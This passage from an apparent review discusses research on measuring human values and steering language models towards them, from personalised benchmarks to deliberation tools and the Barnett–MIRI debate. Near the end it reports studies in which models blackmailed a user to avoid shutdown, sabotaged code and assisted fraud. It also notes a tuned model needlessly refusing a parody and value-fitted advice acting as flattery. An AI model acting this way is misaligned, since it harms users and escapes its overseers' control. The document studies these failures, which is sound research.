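If people's choices reflected different values, people might also favour different AI models. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, tested this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own questions. They ranked 20 models separately for each of the 115 users with at least 25 votes, then compared each user's ranking with the ranking from everyone's votes.

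Gârbacea and colleagues used two methods to rank the models for each user. The Bradley-Terry method, which has the same formula as the common type of reward model, finds the scores that best fit all of a user's votes together. The Elo method, which comes from chess, starts every model with the same rating and adjusts the ratings of the two compared models after each vote. With Bradley-Terry, users' rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking, and the correlation was below 0.1 for 57% of users. With Elo, the average was 0.43. The researchers conclude that overall rankings fail to reflect what most users prefer.

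A rough calculation shows how much of this could come from having few votes per user. Users asked 59 different questions on average, so with one vote per question, each of the 20 models would appear in about six of a user's votes. Suppose all users have identical tastes, and the models' true win rates mostly lie between 20% and 80%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A win rate based on six votes has a standard error of about √(0.25/6), or 20 points, so a user's measured win rates would correlate with the true ones at about √(15² / (15² + 20²)) = 0.6. For a user with 25 votes, the standard error is about 32 points and the correlation is about 0.43.

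So even people who agreed completely would appear to disagree a good deal, and the Elo result is weak evidence that their tastes differ.

The calculation doesn't explain the much lower Bradley-Terry figure, which is doubtful for another reason. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Elo smooths users' ratings towards the overall ranking, but a user's Elo ratings depend only on that user's votes. If they partly match the overall ranking, the votes must contain some agreement with it. The Bradley-Terry method used the same votes, but it can be unstable with so few. In its basic form, for instance, it gives an infinitely high score to a model that has won all its comparisons, even if it had only one. The paper's confidence intervals don't account for this instability, because they treat each user's ranking as exact.

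A better check would be to split each user's votes in half, rank the models from each half, and compare the two rankings. If a user's first ranking predicts their second no better than other users' votes do, there is no evidence that the user has their own taste in models.

The researchers found that the topics and style of users' questions helped to predict each user's Elo ratings of the models, with 35% less error than predicting the average ratings for everyone. But they tested this on only 18 users, and used the same 18 to choose the prediction model's design. Even if the result holds up, it may have little to do with values. A programmer may vote for models that write good code, and a novelist for models that write good dialogue, because they need different things.

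### What people ask for in their own words

PRISM's participants also wrote two to five sentences on how an AI model should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale labelled the values in these instructions, using a list based on Schwartz's theory with some additions for AI. Truthfulness was the most common request, appearing in 49% of the instructions, followed by friendliness and care for others at 23%.

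Some requests conflict, so a reward model's single score can't satisfy both sides. Of the 229 people who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't. Of the 162 who mentioned limits on what AI may say, 65% wanted them and 23% opposed them, often calling them censorship.

People also meant different things by truth. Some wanted expert consensus, some wanted every side of an issue, and others wanted unpopular views they thought AI models were suppressing. Two people who both ask for the truth could therefore choose opposite answers about a disputed claim. Many instructions were conditional. For example, one person wanted the AI to sound human only if the user asked for it. A single choice between two answers can't show whether someone dislikes a behaviour always or only by default.

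Asking people directly also has limits. The instructions averaged 40 words, so they mostly contain what came to mind first. Two people labelling the same sample agreed only moderately (kappa 0.49). The instructions also describe what people want from an AI, which may differ from what they value in their own lives. No participant asked for an AI that values wealth or forgiveness, though some of the 1,500 must care about them.

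### What audits of training data measure

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) looked for values in the training data itself. They assigned one main value to each of 6,501 texts from a preference dataset by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The five researchers who did the labelling agreed closely on a trial set of 200 texts (alpha 0.85). Information seeking accounted for 37% of the labels and wisdom or knowledge for 31%, while justice and rights accounted for 3%. Obi and colleagues then trained a language model on these labels and used it to classify this dataset and two others. They report that knowledge and information dominated all three.

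These figures measure how often values come up in the data, not which ones people favor when they choose between answers. The audit of Anthropic's dataset combined chosen and rejected answers. If both answers to a question about visas count as information seeking, a reward model can't learn anything about that value from the choice between them. Justice could matter more than its 3% suggests if people nearly always chose the answer that defended it. "Information seeking" also describes what a user was doing more than it describes a lasting aim.

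The trained model read only the first 128 tokens of each text, or roughly 100 words. In Anthropic's dataset, the chosen and rejected versions of a conversation usually differ only in the last reply, so in longer conversations the model may not have read the replies people were choosing between. An audit would be more useful if it labelled only the two final replies and counted how often people chose the one that expressed a given value.

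### What a dataset needs to identify values

**Matched quality.** The two answers should be equally accurate, clear and long, but differ in the values they express. If that is impossible, researchers can vary the value and the other feature separately, as in the test questions of the Deep Value Benchmark. In the example at the start of this section, they would add pairs in which the answer that respects independence is the shorter one. If people choose that answer 73% of the time when it is longer and 62% when it is shorter, it leads by 1 point when longer and 0.5 points when shorter. If the effects of independence and length add together, independence is worth 0.75 points and length 0.25.

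People should say why they chose an answer and rank the values that mattered. The ranking has to come from them because the order is often hard to recover from the answer alone. Yao and colleagues found that a language model judged 95.3% of the answers in Re³Culture to fit their writers' ranked values, and still judged 84.5% to fit after each writer's top two values were swapped. Stated reasons can be rationalisations, but matched pairs can help check them. If someone says she cares about independence but always picks the longer answer, her stated reason is probably wrong.

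**Repeated questions.** Researchers should show people some pairs of answers again weeks later, in the opposite order or with slightly different wording. People with no settled opinion will often switch, and those who just pick the first answer will seem to change their minds when the order changes. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that repeating even a small share of the questions would be useful. Letting people say they have no preference would also help, because they wouldn't have to invent one.

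Weaker preferences also take more choices to detect. If someone favours one value over another 75% of the time, about 16 matched pairs are enough to put her rate two standard errors above 50%. For a 60% preference, it takes about 100. Ten values form 45 such comparisons, so measuring one person's priorities from her choices alone could take thousands of votes if her preferences are weak. Researchers can measure a group's average priorities with far fewer votes from each person.

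## Adjusting an AI model to measured values

Even an accurate account of people's values affects an AI model only once developers find a way to make the model use it. Developers have tried this with one user's questionnaire scores, an organisation's written code, and the views of groups whose members disagree.

### Advice for one person

In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) fitted a model's advice to people's answers to the 57-item PVQ. They started with a representative sample of 959 Americans and picked 152 whose profiles differed as much as possible. Language models wrote 1,501 scenarios in which values conflict, each ending with a request for advice. In one, the writer's exhausted aunt is caring for a grandmother who is having chemotherapy. The aunt doesn't always refill the pill organiser, but she insists she can manage.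 The writer wonders whether to propose a family rota, which might embarrass the aunt.

A language model first rates how relevant each of the 19 values is to the question, as 0, 0.5 or 1. The program multiplies this rating by the person's centred score for the value and keeps the two values with the highest products. Suppose Tom, with these invented scores, asks about the aunt:

| Value | Tom's score | Relevance | Product |
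|---|---|---|---|
| Not upsetting others | +1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Tradition | +1.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Caring for one's own circle | +0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Protecting nature | +1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Freedom of action | −0.9 | 0.5 | −0.45 |

The program chooses tradition and not upsetting others. It leaves out protecting nature, Tom's most important value, because that has nothing to do with the question. It also finds up to two relevant values that he rates below his own average and tells the model to give them less weight, in this case freedom of action. Taken literally, the rule for choosing values would select irrelevant ones if Tom rated every relevant value below his average, because the relevant values would all have negative products and the irrelevant ones would have a product of 0.

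The researchers used the chosen values in three ways. Prompting means naming and defining the values in the model's instructions. Activation steering adds numbers to the model's internal calculations as it writes, to push it towards answers that express a value. Preference tuning trains the model to favour the answer in each pair that expresses the value. For this, the researchers trained a small add-on for each value and left the original model, Llama 3.1 8B, unchanged.

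GPT-4o-mini then rated how strongly each answer expressed each value. The table shows the average rank correlation between these ratings and the user's scores, for the values relevant to the scenario. It also shows another model's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how well the reasons supported the advice.

| Information or method | Correlation with the user's values | Quality of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
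| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Full value profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Chosen values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Chosen values in the prompt, plus activation steering | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Chosen values in the prompt, plus preference tuning | 0.522 | 3.41 |

The average-profile problem can't explain these gains, because the first row already shows how well advice written for nobody in particular fits these users.

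Demographic details added almost nothing here, so a developer who used them to personalise a model would risk stereotyping users with little benefit to them. But the researchers had picked people with unusually different profiles, whom group averages fit badly, so demographics might do somewhat better with a random sample.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh conclude that choosing the relevant values matters more than how much a model knows about the user. But one of their checks suggests that most of the advantage over the full profile comes from telling the model which relevant values matter less to the user. In a smaller set of answers, leaving out those values lowered the correlation from 0.363 to 0.295, about the same as with the full profile.

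The effect is also small for human readers. Fifty-one people rated how strongly answers expressed particular values, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave the chosen values an average of 4.62 when the prompt had named them and 4.44 when it hadn't, while their ratings of irrelevant values stayed the same. This test covered only prompting, and readers might notice tuning more.

The study measures which values the model's answers express. It wasn't designed to predict what users would choose, and no user judged whether the advice suited them. The correlation of 0.522 therefore can't be compared with the figures for predicting people's answers.

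Advice can fit someone's values and still be bad. Tom's profile would push the model towards telling him to keep the peace, even though his grandmother may be missing her pills. This is a form of flattery, since the model would recommend what he was already inclined to do. The scenarios can't be used to measure how serious the problem is, because the researchers designed them so that both options are about equally defensible. A better test would include scenarios in which one option is clearly dangerous, and check whether the model still recommends it to people whose values favour it. A system could use the profile to decide which considerations to discuss first, but still mention those the user tends to neglect.

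Personalisation worked better for some users than others. With preference tuning, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.61 depending on the user's most important value. Self-enhancement values, such as power and wealth, were the hardest to express. The researchers suspect this is because the model is cautious and considerate by default. The model that judged the reasoning may have a similar bias. It gave the tuned answers 3.41 for reasoning in the main test, but people gave a sample of them 3.88.

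A value profile is also sensitive personal data. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used questionnaires that people had agreed to fill in, and they think such a system must first have users' consent, which users can withdraw. A company could instead infer profiles from people's chats without telling them, and those people then couldn't correct errors. Using only two values per question doesn't protect privacy, because choosing them requires the whole profile. The system would rarely have to use the profile, though. In a sample of 10,000 opening messages to a chatbot, only 92 asked for personal advice, and 23 of those involved a conflict of values.

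The same method could help someone manipulate users. A car dealer's chatbot could work out which of Tom's values are relevant to buying a car and present an expensive model as a way to live by them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh think that people are likely to find answers fitted to their values more persuasive, though they didn't measure this. They say that no change to the method can remove the risk, and suggest telling users when a system has tailored an answer to their values. This would help with honest companies, but rules on who may store value profiles, and for what purpose, would probably do more to protect users from the others.

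### Training a model on a document

An organisation may want a model to follow its written code of conduct, regardless of the user's values. In *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text*, Padhi, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2024) describe how they did this at IBM without human labelling, using the company's 46-page business conduct guidelines and, separately, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

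A program splits the document into passages (78 for the guidelines). A large "teacher" model writes questions about situations that each passage covers and answers them from the passage alone. It also picks out the passages that contain values and writes more questions about them, each with one answer that is faithful to the passage and one that contradicts it. A smaller model, Mistral 7B, learns to imitate the first set of answers, then trains on the pairs to prefer the faithful answers. The guidelines yielded about 287,000 examples, or nearly 3,700 per passage.

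Another language model compared the answers of different versions in pairs. The table shows how often each version won.

| Version | IBM guidelines | Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the raw text, with a retrieved passage | 52.4% | 49.7% |
| Trained to imitate the teacher's answers | 60.3% | 64.9% |
| Also trained on the pairs | 61.5% | 64.0% |
| Also trained on the pairs, with a retrieved passage | 39.0% | 47.8% |

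Most of the benefit came from imitating the teacher, and the pairs of faithful and contradictory answers made no clear difference. Giving the trained model a passage from the document made it perform worse, even when it was the right passage. The researchers suspect that what the model has learned conflicts with what it reads.

The results don't show that training is worth the effort, because the comparisons leave out the easiest alternative, which is to give the original model the relevant passage with each question. The test questions also came from the same process as the training questions, and no people judged the answers, so a model could score well by learning to write like the teacher.

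One example suggests that the model learned something other than the Declaration's values, perhaps a general caution. When a user asked for an impression of Donald Trump, the original model wrote a short parody, while the version trained on the Declaration replied that it couldn't do impressions. Padhi and colleagues present the trained version's answers as better, but the Declaration protects freedom of expression and contains nothing against parody.

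### The moral graph

A written code settles in advance whose values count, but if a large group has no such code, somebody has to decide what a model should do when people's values conflict. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) argues against simply voting on values or averaging them, because this ignores the situations in which each value applies and what people learn over time. It proposes a moral graph, which records which values people consider wiser than others in a given situation.

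Their values are more specific than Schwartz's. They define a value as what a person pays attention to when choosing, as long as it matters to the person for its own sake. For example, instead of "freedom", a value might be looking for ways to encourage a person to make her own choice without imposing an agenda.

The method was tested on a representative sample of 500 Americans, who each chose one of three questions that a chatbot might receive. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another came from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and the third asked about the weapons used by rioters at the US Capitol on January 6. GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should consider. If someone began with a slogan, such as "abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked what good thing lay behind the slogan or asked about choices they had made. For 97% of participants,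 the interview led to a "values card", a short list of what they pay attention to.

GPT-4 then wrote stories about invented people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the graph received a link from the first value to the second. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 links.

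To find the best value for a situation, the researchers used PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. A value scores highly if other high-scoring values link to it. Suppose some people say that offering support is wiser than giving orders, and others say that helping someone think for herself is wiser than offering support. Helping someone think for herself then also benefits from the votes for offering support, even if nobody compared it with giving orders.

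In the survey afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position. These results are encouraging for such divisive subjects, but people who have just had a sympathetic interview may say the same about almost any graph. Showing some participants a random position for their value would have revealed how much their answers depended on the actual graph.

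I would put less weight on the individual links.

If 500 people each see three stories, they can cast at most 1,500 votes, an average of no more than 15 per link. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have agreed because the story was persuasive. The researchers acknowledge this risk, and they could measure it by showing some people the same change in reverse.

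The graph may give weight to relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance, though the evidence here is a single example from one question. Among participants who mentioned having had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "informed autonomy". As more people took part, this value rose towards the top when the researchers ranked values by PageRank, but slipped slightly when they counted only direct votes.

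Klingefjord and colleagues hadn't yet trained a model on the graph, so their results show what participants thought of the process but not whether they would like the resulting AI.

### The Habermas Machine

A group can also agree on a text without agreeing on which values are wiser. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built a system at Google DeepMind that writes such texts (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

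Groups of about five people in the UK discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. A language model drafted many group statements from these opinions, and a reward model predicted how each person would rank the drafts. The system combined the predicted rankings as in an election to select the leading statements. Participants then ranked those statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, which the system used to write a new set of statements.

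Suppose the reward model predicts these rankings of three drafts:

| Members | Predicted ranking |
|---|---|
| Two | A, C, B |
| Two | B, C, A |
| One | C, A, B |

Draft C has the fewest first places, but it wins because it beats both A and B by three votes to two. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that one member of the first pair ranks the drafts A, B, C. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so there is no clear winner. One wrong prediction can therefore cause a small group to lose its best compromise before anyone sees it.

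This reward model makes a separate prediction for each person, unlike those that developers use to train chatbots. It uses the person's opinion on the question and does not need a value profile. The researchers trained it on people's actual rankings, and it did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that they only prompted.

In 75 groups, a randomly chosen participant also acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Group members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced mediator.

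The discussions also increased agreement within groups by about eight points on average, measured as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. Agreement didn't change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. Statements by human mediators seemed to have a similar effect when the group preferred them, so the benefit may come from good mediation, whether a person or an AI provides it.

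A system designed to win approval might favor the majority's opinions. To check this, Tessler and colleagues estimated how much each side's opinions contributed to the statements. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which rose to 0.36 after the criticisms. Even so, people's own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

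Views also shifted in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The researchers found no significant link between the slant of the statements and the direction people's views moved. Their estimate was positive but imprecise, so it doesn't rule out a small persuasive effect.

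Later work deals mainly with fairness and scale. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the reward model may be less accurate for people who express themselves less clearly or write in non-standard English. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions. For 1,000 people, they propose 100 tables of ten, with the system combining the tables' statements in stages. Each stage would be easier to check, but a view held by two people at every table, 200 in total, could disappear in the first round.

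*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, another 2026 paper, addresses this kind of problem.

The paper calls for voting rules that guarantee minorities some influence in every discussion, since influence can be fair on average even when a minority has none in some discussions.

*Habermolt* (2026) addresses a different limitation, that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, which saves time but makes prediction errors more serious. In the Habermas Machine, people rank the final statements themselves, but a representative that misjudged someone's views could go unnoticed unless that person checked its work.

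*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review, describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, even a fair system will represent only the people who take part. Some people also object to making consensus the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that Habermas never meant consensus to be the aim of deliberation, so optimising for it may work against people's freedom to reason together.

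### Side effects of tuning for one value

Training a model to follow one value can change how it handles other values. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, measured this effect with 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude. They tuned four open models separately for each of 49 values, using both preference pairs and example answers, and tested them on 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict.

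The score measures a change as a fraction of the largest possible change in the same direction. Suppose a model acts honestly in 60% of the relevant scenarios. If tuning it for warmth lowers this to 45%, the score is (0.45 − 0.60)/0.60 = −0.25, because the model has lost a quarter of its honest choices. If honesty instead rises to 70%, the score is (0.70 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = +0.25, because the model has made a quarter of the possible improvement.

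The researchers then tried to predict these side effects before training. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted them, with a correlation of 0.05. A better method compared the model's internal activity when it gave answers that supported or opposed each value. If two values produced similar patterns, tuning for one was more likely to strengthen the other. The best such methods reached a correlation of 0.45, out of a possible 0.89 or so. Developers could use these methods to decide which side effects to test for first, but they aren't accurate enough to replace the tests.

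Poole and Jahanbakhsh expect that steering a model towards one value will also move it towards neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle and away from opposite ones, but that may not hold for values in a model. Liu and colleagues sorted values into four groups by the model's internal activity. These groups matched the side effects better than 16 categories that draw on theories of human values, including Schwartz's. The four groups scored 2.61 standard deviations above random grouping, and the 16 categories 1.62.

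Training a model to have particular values or traits can have the side effect of making it flatter users more. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which training models to be warmer made them less accurate and more likely to agree with users, and another in which training on a variety of good values made models more validating. They also cite work in which training on particular good traits improved behaviour more broadly.

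Compatible values may also be more stable. Liu and colleagues trained a model on 64 sets of six values, then inserted a reply that violated those values into its conversations, as if the model had written it. Models trained on sets with more similar internal patterns were more likely to return to their values afterwards (correlation 0.43). This complicates personalisation, because a real person's most important values may conflict.

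In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study, human readers found that prompting left irrelevant values unchanged, but they didn't check the tuned model for this. Anyone who tunes a model to a user's values should therefore retest its honesty and accuracy, as well as test the values they meant to change.

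## Whether predicting values is enough for alignment

Researchers disagree about how much it would help alignment if a model could predict, about as reliably as a close friend, which outcomes a person would welcome and which would horrify her. Some think this would solve a large part of the alignment problem. Others think it would solve only the easy part, because a system can predict what people want without acting on it.

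### The hopeful argument

Before language models, many people who worried about advanced AI imagined that programmers would give it a utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes, and that the AI would do whatever scored highest. Anything the formula left out could then lead to disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told a story about a man who asks a genie to get his mother further from the centre of a burning building, and the genie throws her out. His wish left out that he wanted her alive and unhurt, and he could have gone on adding conditions for a long time. Nate Soares, also at MIRI, gave the example of the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which fills a cauldron for Mickey Mouse and keeps pouring until the room floods.

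*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) argues that GPT-4 made specifying good outcomes look much easier than MIRI had suggested. When asked whether an outcome is good or bad, GPT-4 answers about as sensibly as an ordinary person, so nobody has to write out what makes an outcome good. Barnett argues that these judgements are more useful than knowledge hidden inside a machine because anyone can ask for them and read them. Another system could, in principle, use them as its goal. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about the answers, or that MIRI expected AI to misunderstand people. A year later, he added that language models usually do what users mean, unlike the AI in older stories, which followed instructions literally.

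Models' poor results on predicting individuals' answers weaken this argument less than it might seem, because hardly anyone would disagree about the mother, and models are much better at predicting what people in general approve of than how individuals differ. The poor results matter more for decisions on which reasonable people disagree.

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth (2020) gives a reason to expect that training on text would produce usable knowledge of values, but first explains why accurate prediction is not enough. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they did, so in a sense it would contain their values, but nobody would know where in the simulation to find them. Developers have to locate the values before they can make them a system's goal.

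Networks trained only to predict often have a single neuron, or a simple pattern of activity, that responds to trees. Wentworth thinks this happens because the concept of a tree summarises how a huge number of molecules affect anything further away, so using it helps a network with limited capacity predict well. He thinks human values may be a similar summary, and gives a 70% chance that networks trained to predict end up with a simple representation of them.

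The next step is to train the network on people's feedback, which is only a rough guide to their values. The network could learn to use its representation of human values, or it could learn to predict the raters, including their mistakes. Wentworth thinks it will learn to use its representation of values only if the feedback is good enough to identify human values but too noisy for the network to work out exactly how the raters err. He gives this a 10–20% chance if the first step succeeds. Multiplying that by the chance that the first step succeeds gives 7–14%, in line with his overall estimate of about 10%.

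These are one person's guesses from 2020, but they show where he thinks the difficulty lies. Even if better prediction made the first step certain, his estimate of the overall chance of success would be no more than 20%.

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, by Andrea Wynn, Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths, provides some experimental evidence that the right concepts help. They had simple learning programs choose repeatedly among actions and rewarded them for choosing the more moral ones. Programs learned better, and behaved more safely while learning, when their measure of how similar actions are was closer to people's. But the reward gave the programs their goal, so the experiment doesn't show that a program with human-like concepts would act morally without such a reward.

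### Knowing what people want and acting on it

MIRI's reply is named after Rob Bensinger's essay "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care". In its scenario, programmers give an early AI a slightly wrong goal. As the AI becomes more intelligent, it learns exactly what they meant, but by then it is pursuing the goal they gave it, and understanding their intentions gives it no reason to switch. MIRI compared this to people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but don't conclude that contraception is abhorrent.

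Yudkowsky told Barnett that he had never doubted that a superintelligent AI could predict which outcomes people would approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because developers have to make the AI pursue those values in full, and they have no reliable way to make it pursue even something simple. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be part of the design but don't address the main difficulty.

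Barnett's supporters replied that the target now has a short description, because a program can include an instruction to ask a language model what is good instead of containing human values itself. Critics pointed out that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers is just as short, and nobody thinks it would solve alignment. The comparison is a little unfair, since a stranger would be slow and know nothing about the situation, while a language model could be part of the system and have all its information. But in both cases, something still has to make the system act on the answer.

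*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* questions the order of events in Bensinger's story, in which the AI gets its goal first and its understanding later. Language models learn what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness" from human text very early, so later training can build on those concepts. The essay grants that a model could have the concepts without being motivated by them.

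This is a good reason to think that language models are a better starting point than the AI Bensinger imagined, but it doesn't settle which concept they will learn from training. As models improve, they can represent human values more easily, but also every other concept, including whatever gets a high rating. That depends on which concept fits the feedback more easily, and better prediction doesn't necessarily make human values the easier fit.

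Soares had a different objection. GPT-4 can work out what to do when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, but he thinks the hard part is describing a good outcome in a way that holds up when a very powerful system searches for ways to achieve it. Ordinary people can't do this directly either. Barnett asked him to name a moral judgement that people could make but models still couldn't by, say, 2028. Soares didn't think they disagreed about which judgements models would be able to make. They disagreed about what the judgements are for, since an answer good enough to guide an everyday decision may not be good enough as the goal of a powerful search.

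### What models say and what they do

Several groups have tested whether models act on the values they express. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire and then 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. Each question offered four actions, each expressing a different value. The correlation between the models' questionnaire scores and their choices was only 0.32. It was 0.41 for 47 people who took the questionnaire and a shorter set of questions.

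These figures are imprecise because each profile has only ten values. A single correlation of 0.32, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.8. Averaging over ten models hardly helps, because their choices were nearly identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair.

The models' choices also correlated at 0.99 with the average person's. One explanation is that some values lead to better advice. If the action that expresses power is usually a bad way to deal with a sick relative, both models and people will avoid it, however they rate power on a questionnaire. The "actions" were written options, so the study compares two kinds of answer rather than stated values with actual behavior.

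When the researchers named a value, four of the models picked the action that expressed it 88.7% of the time. Telling a model to answer as a person who held the value lowered its accuracy, by up to 6.6 points for one value with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Huang and colleagues call this resistance to role-play. But the role-play instruction is also vaguer, since a person who values achievement doesn't choose it on every occasion.

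In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested models in a setting closer to everyday use. For each of 104 real requests to chatbots and advice columns, they calculated how likely each of eight open models was to write each of five possible replies. Earlier research had linked the replies to values by asking people how similar each reply was to their own thinking. A model's score for a value was the average log-probability of the replies linked to that value. The resulting ranking of values had an average rank correlation of about 0.3 with the ranking from a questionnaire, compared with 0.74 between two versions of the questionnaire.

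Models seem to answer value questionnaires consistently partly because the questions make their purpose obvious. When the researchers reworded items to hide which value they measured, the models' answers to items about the same value became less consistent. Telling a model to answer as a person with certain demographics also shifted its questionnaire answers roughly as it should, but didn't shift the replies it was likely to give in the same way. Checking a simulated person only with a questionnaire could therefore miss this mismatch. The same study found that people's own questionnaire scores did help predict which replies they identified with, so the choice of replies alone doesn't explain the weak link between models' questionnaire answers and their likely replies.

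A third comparison has models rate actions one at a time, choose between two actions, and write their own answers. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) did this with 5,144 situations and 35 versions of open models. Only 17 versions gave enough usable answers to compare ratings with choices. The median model chose the action it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. The ranking of values in its ratings correlated at 0.73 with the ranking in its choices, but at only 0.43 with the ranking in its written answers.

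Part of that drop comes from the program that labelled the free answers. It found no value in nearly half of them, and its top value matched another detector's only 31% of the time. These weaknesses in value detectors make it hard to tell how far a model's behavior departs from its stated values.

All three studies give good reasons not to infer how a model will act from its questionnaire scores. They are weaker evidence that models know what is right and don't care, because nobody had asked the models to follow the values they had endorsed. A better test puts a model in a situation where an action is clearly wrong but useful to it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while working as autonomous agents in experimental scenarios. A year earlier, models had blackmailed a user to avoid being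 shut down. Ignorance of what people think about blackmail is unlikely to explain such behavior.

### Can training close the gap?

Training can make a large difference in the same kind of scenario. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, on three fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They then gave it different kinds of extra training.

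| Extra training | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that reason about ethics | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's constitution | 19% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone did little, even though the examples closely resembled the tests. Adding the reasons for the behaviour helped far more. Training on conversations in which the AI advised a user worked as well as training on the larger set of dilemmas, with about a twenty-eighth as much text, although the user faced the dilemma rather than the AI. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate, broader audit of its behaviour, whereas training directly on similar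 dilemmas had not improved the audit results.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and rewrote the advice itself, given instructions and the relevant part of the constitution. So the model could already explain what a good person should do, yet it misbehaved in 22% of the tests. This supports MIRI's distinction between knowing what is good and acting on it. It also supports Barnett's side, because developers used what the model knew to change how it acted, without new information about ethics from human raters.

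The tests are fictional, and a low rate of misbehavior in them doesn't guarantee good conduct elsewhere. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on such dilemmas, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving admirably. This cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement from such documents lasted through later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from a similar approach. Documents about badly behaved AI made a model worse in closely related tests, but the effect mostly disappeared once the model learned to reason. In more realistic tests of chat and agent work, reading about well-behaved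 rather than badly behaved AI made no substantial difference.

The two groups used different models, documents and tests, so it isn't clear why they disagree. To find out, someone would have to train one model on both sets of documents and run both sets of tests. It seems that training can turn knowledge of values into better conduct, but that developers can't yet predict when the improvement will carry over.

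The same examples can teach models different values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read different documents about their intended behaviour, then trained them on identical examples. The models generalised to different values depending on which documents they had read. The Deep Value Benchmark found a similar ambiguity in people's choices. A developer can't tell which values a model has picked up by checking only whether it imitates the examples correctly.

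### Aims and mistakes can look the same

Even a system that reliably tries to do what a person values has to work out what those values are, and it can't do so from behaviour alone. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). Explaining a choice requires an account of the person's aims and of how the person gets from aims to choices, which the paper calls a planner. Different combinations of aims and planner can produce exactly the same behaviour.

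Take Tom, who can spend an evening calling his sister, watching television or drinking alone, and always calls his sister.

| Account of Tom | Calling | Television | Drinking | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 2 | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest value |
| Exact opposite | −2 | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest value |
| No aims | 0 | 0 | 0 | Calls out of habit |

The option with the highest value under some aims R always has the lowest value under −R. The first two accounts therefore predict the same choice in every situation, and no further data on what Tom does can distinguish them. But a system designed to help him would connect the call if the first account were true and cut the line if the second were.

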